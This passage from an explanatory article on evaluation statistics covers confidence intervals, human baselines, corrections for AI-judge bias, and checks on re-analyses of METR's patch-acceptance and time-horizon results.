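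The baseline is also an estimate, based on about 47 human patches, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%. METR's own intervals leave this uncertainty out. Over that range, the adjusted gap would vary from about 18 to 30 points, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact baseline. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, advises that human baselines "should themselves be statistically robust".

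Some biases are harder to measure. Maintainers may have recognized human patches that their projects had already merged, which would make the baseline too high and the AI patches look worse. But METR told them not to require tests in patches, which helped the AI. The study counted a request for changes as a rejection, although in practice a programmer would revise the patch and resubmit it.

### Error bars in AI evaluations

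Few papers report the uncertainty that these checks depend on. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% included a human baseline. Papers that refute claims may do better or worse. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such statistics, cites a 2018 survey that found language-processing researchers routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests, and a 2020 study that found many standard test sets were too small to reliably detect the effects that papers claimed.

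Miller recommends reporting the standard error next to every score, along with the number of questions and the number of groups of related questions. In one of his examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect differences of 13.2 points or more when each question is asked once, and 7.5 points or more when each is asked ten times.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives similar figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. If two models each score around 50% and the analysis treats their scores as separate samples, a gap has to be about 11 points to be significant. If the analysis pairs the answers to each question and averages over repeated runs, a gap of 2 to 4 points can be enough. A 5-point gain that a critic dismisses as noise under the first analysis may therefore be significant under the second.

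The usual interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of test results from models whose true accuracy they had set, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. When every answer is wrong, the usual interval has zero width, as if the model's true accuracy were certain. If a model fails all 25 attempts at a puzzle, the usual interval runs from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval, one of the two kinds that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to about 13%.

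Scores from an AI judge need an extra correction. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running significance tests directly on them. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when the judge agreed with people almost perfectly. Such a judge can still slightly favour one model's style, and over many answers that preference becomes statistically significant.

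The remedy is to have people also grade a random sample of the answers. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 1,000 answers. On a random 100 of them, it accepts 62 and people accept 55, so its score is about 7 points too high and the corrected score is 53%. The confidence interval must also reflect the small size of the human-graded sample. Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human grades.

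### Checking the re-analysis, and when to stop

A re-analysis can fail the same checks as the refutation. The re-analysis in the worked example assumed that all problems are equally hard. Suppose the model never makes a mistake on half of them and solves 80% of the short problems in the other half. It still solves 90% of the short problems. But with constant reliability it would solve all of the easy long problems and .8⁶, or 26%, of the hard ones, for an average of 63%. The measured 49% would then be 14 points too low instead of 4, which is above the agreed threshold of 10. The re-analysis is therefore incomplete, because its assumption of equal difficulty favours the model and the possible error is larger than the stated uncertainty.

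NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends that evaluators disclose such assumptions and demonstrates a method that estimates the difficulty of each question. A simpler solution is to build each long problem from six short ones drawn at random. If length makes no difference to the model, its average chance of solving all six is .9⁶, or 53%, however much the short problems differ in difficulty. If the model solves 50% of 1,000 such problems, the extra loss is 3 points, with an interval from about −1 to +8. This design tests only the effect of length, because the six parts do not depend on each other as the steps of one long argument do.

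The one known bias left is that raising a noisy score to the sixth power gives a result slightly too high on average. With 100 short problems, this would have inflated the predicted long score by 0.9 points, but with 4,000 it adds only about 0.02. Correcting it could not change the conclusion, so it is reasonable to stop here.

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, an online post, shows what can happen when a re-analysis skips the planted-effect check. It used METR's merge data to argue that models had not improved at programming for over a year. The post predicted each model's acceptance rate from those of the other four, once with a rising line and once with a constant. The constant had the lower average squared error, 0.0100 against 0.0129.

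But with these five release dates and 95 tasks per model, a rising line would be expected to beat a constant only if the true rate rose by roughly 10 points a year or more, so slower progress would tend to look like no progress. The first model came out eight months before the second, so predicting its rate means extending a line far back from four models released over about seven months. Commenters also objected that some of the five models were not their makers' strongest. METR's own finding, that acceptance rates had improved more slowly than test scores, lost significance when the researchers kept only the models that had been the best available at release.

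METR (2026) audited its own estimates of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. Fixing a modelling mistake had just lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by up to 35%. Most of these changes stayed within the published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR concluded that the choice of tasks was a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

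That is a good reason to collect more tasks instead of refining the analysis further, but only if the corrections are also small when combined. Most of METR's corrections lowered the estimate. Adjusting for noise in the task lengths and leaving out the public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes. Both steps are debatable. METR found no sign that the model had memorized the public tasks, and when METR added as much noise as the data probably already contained, the effect ranged from nothing to a 150% increase.
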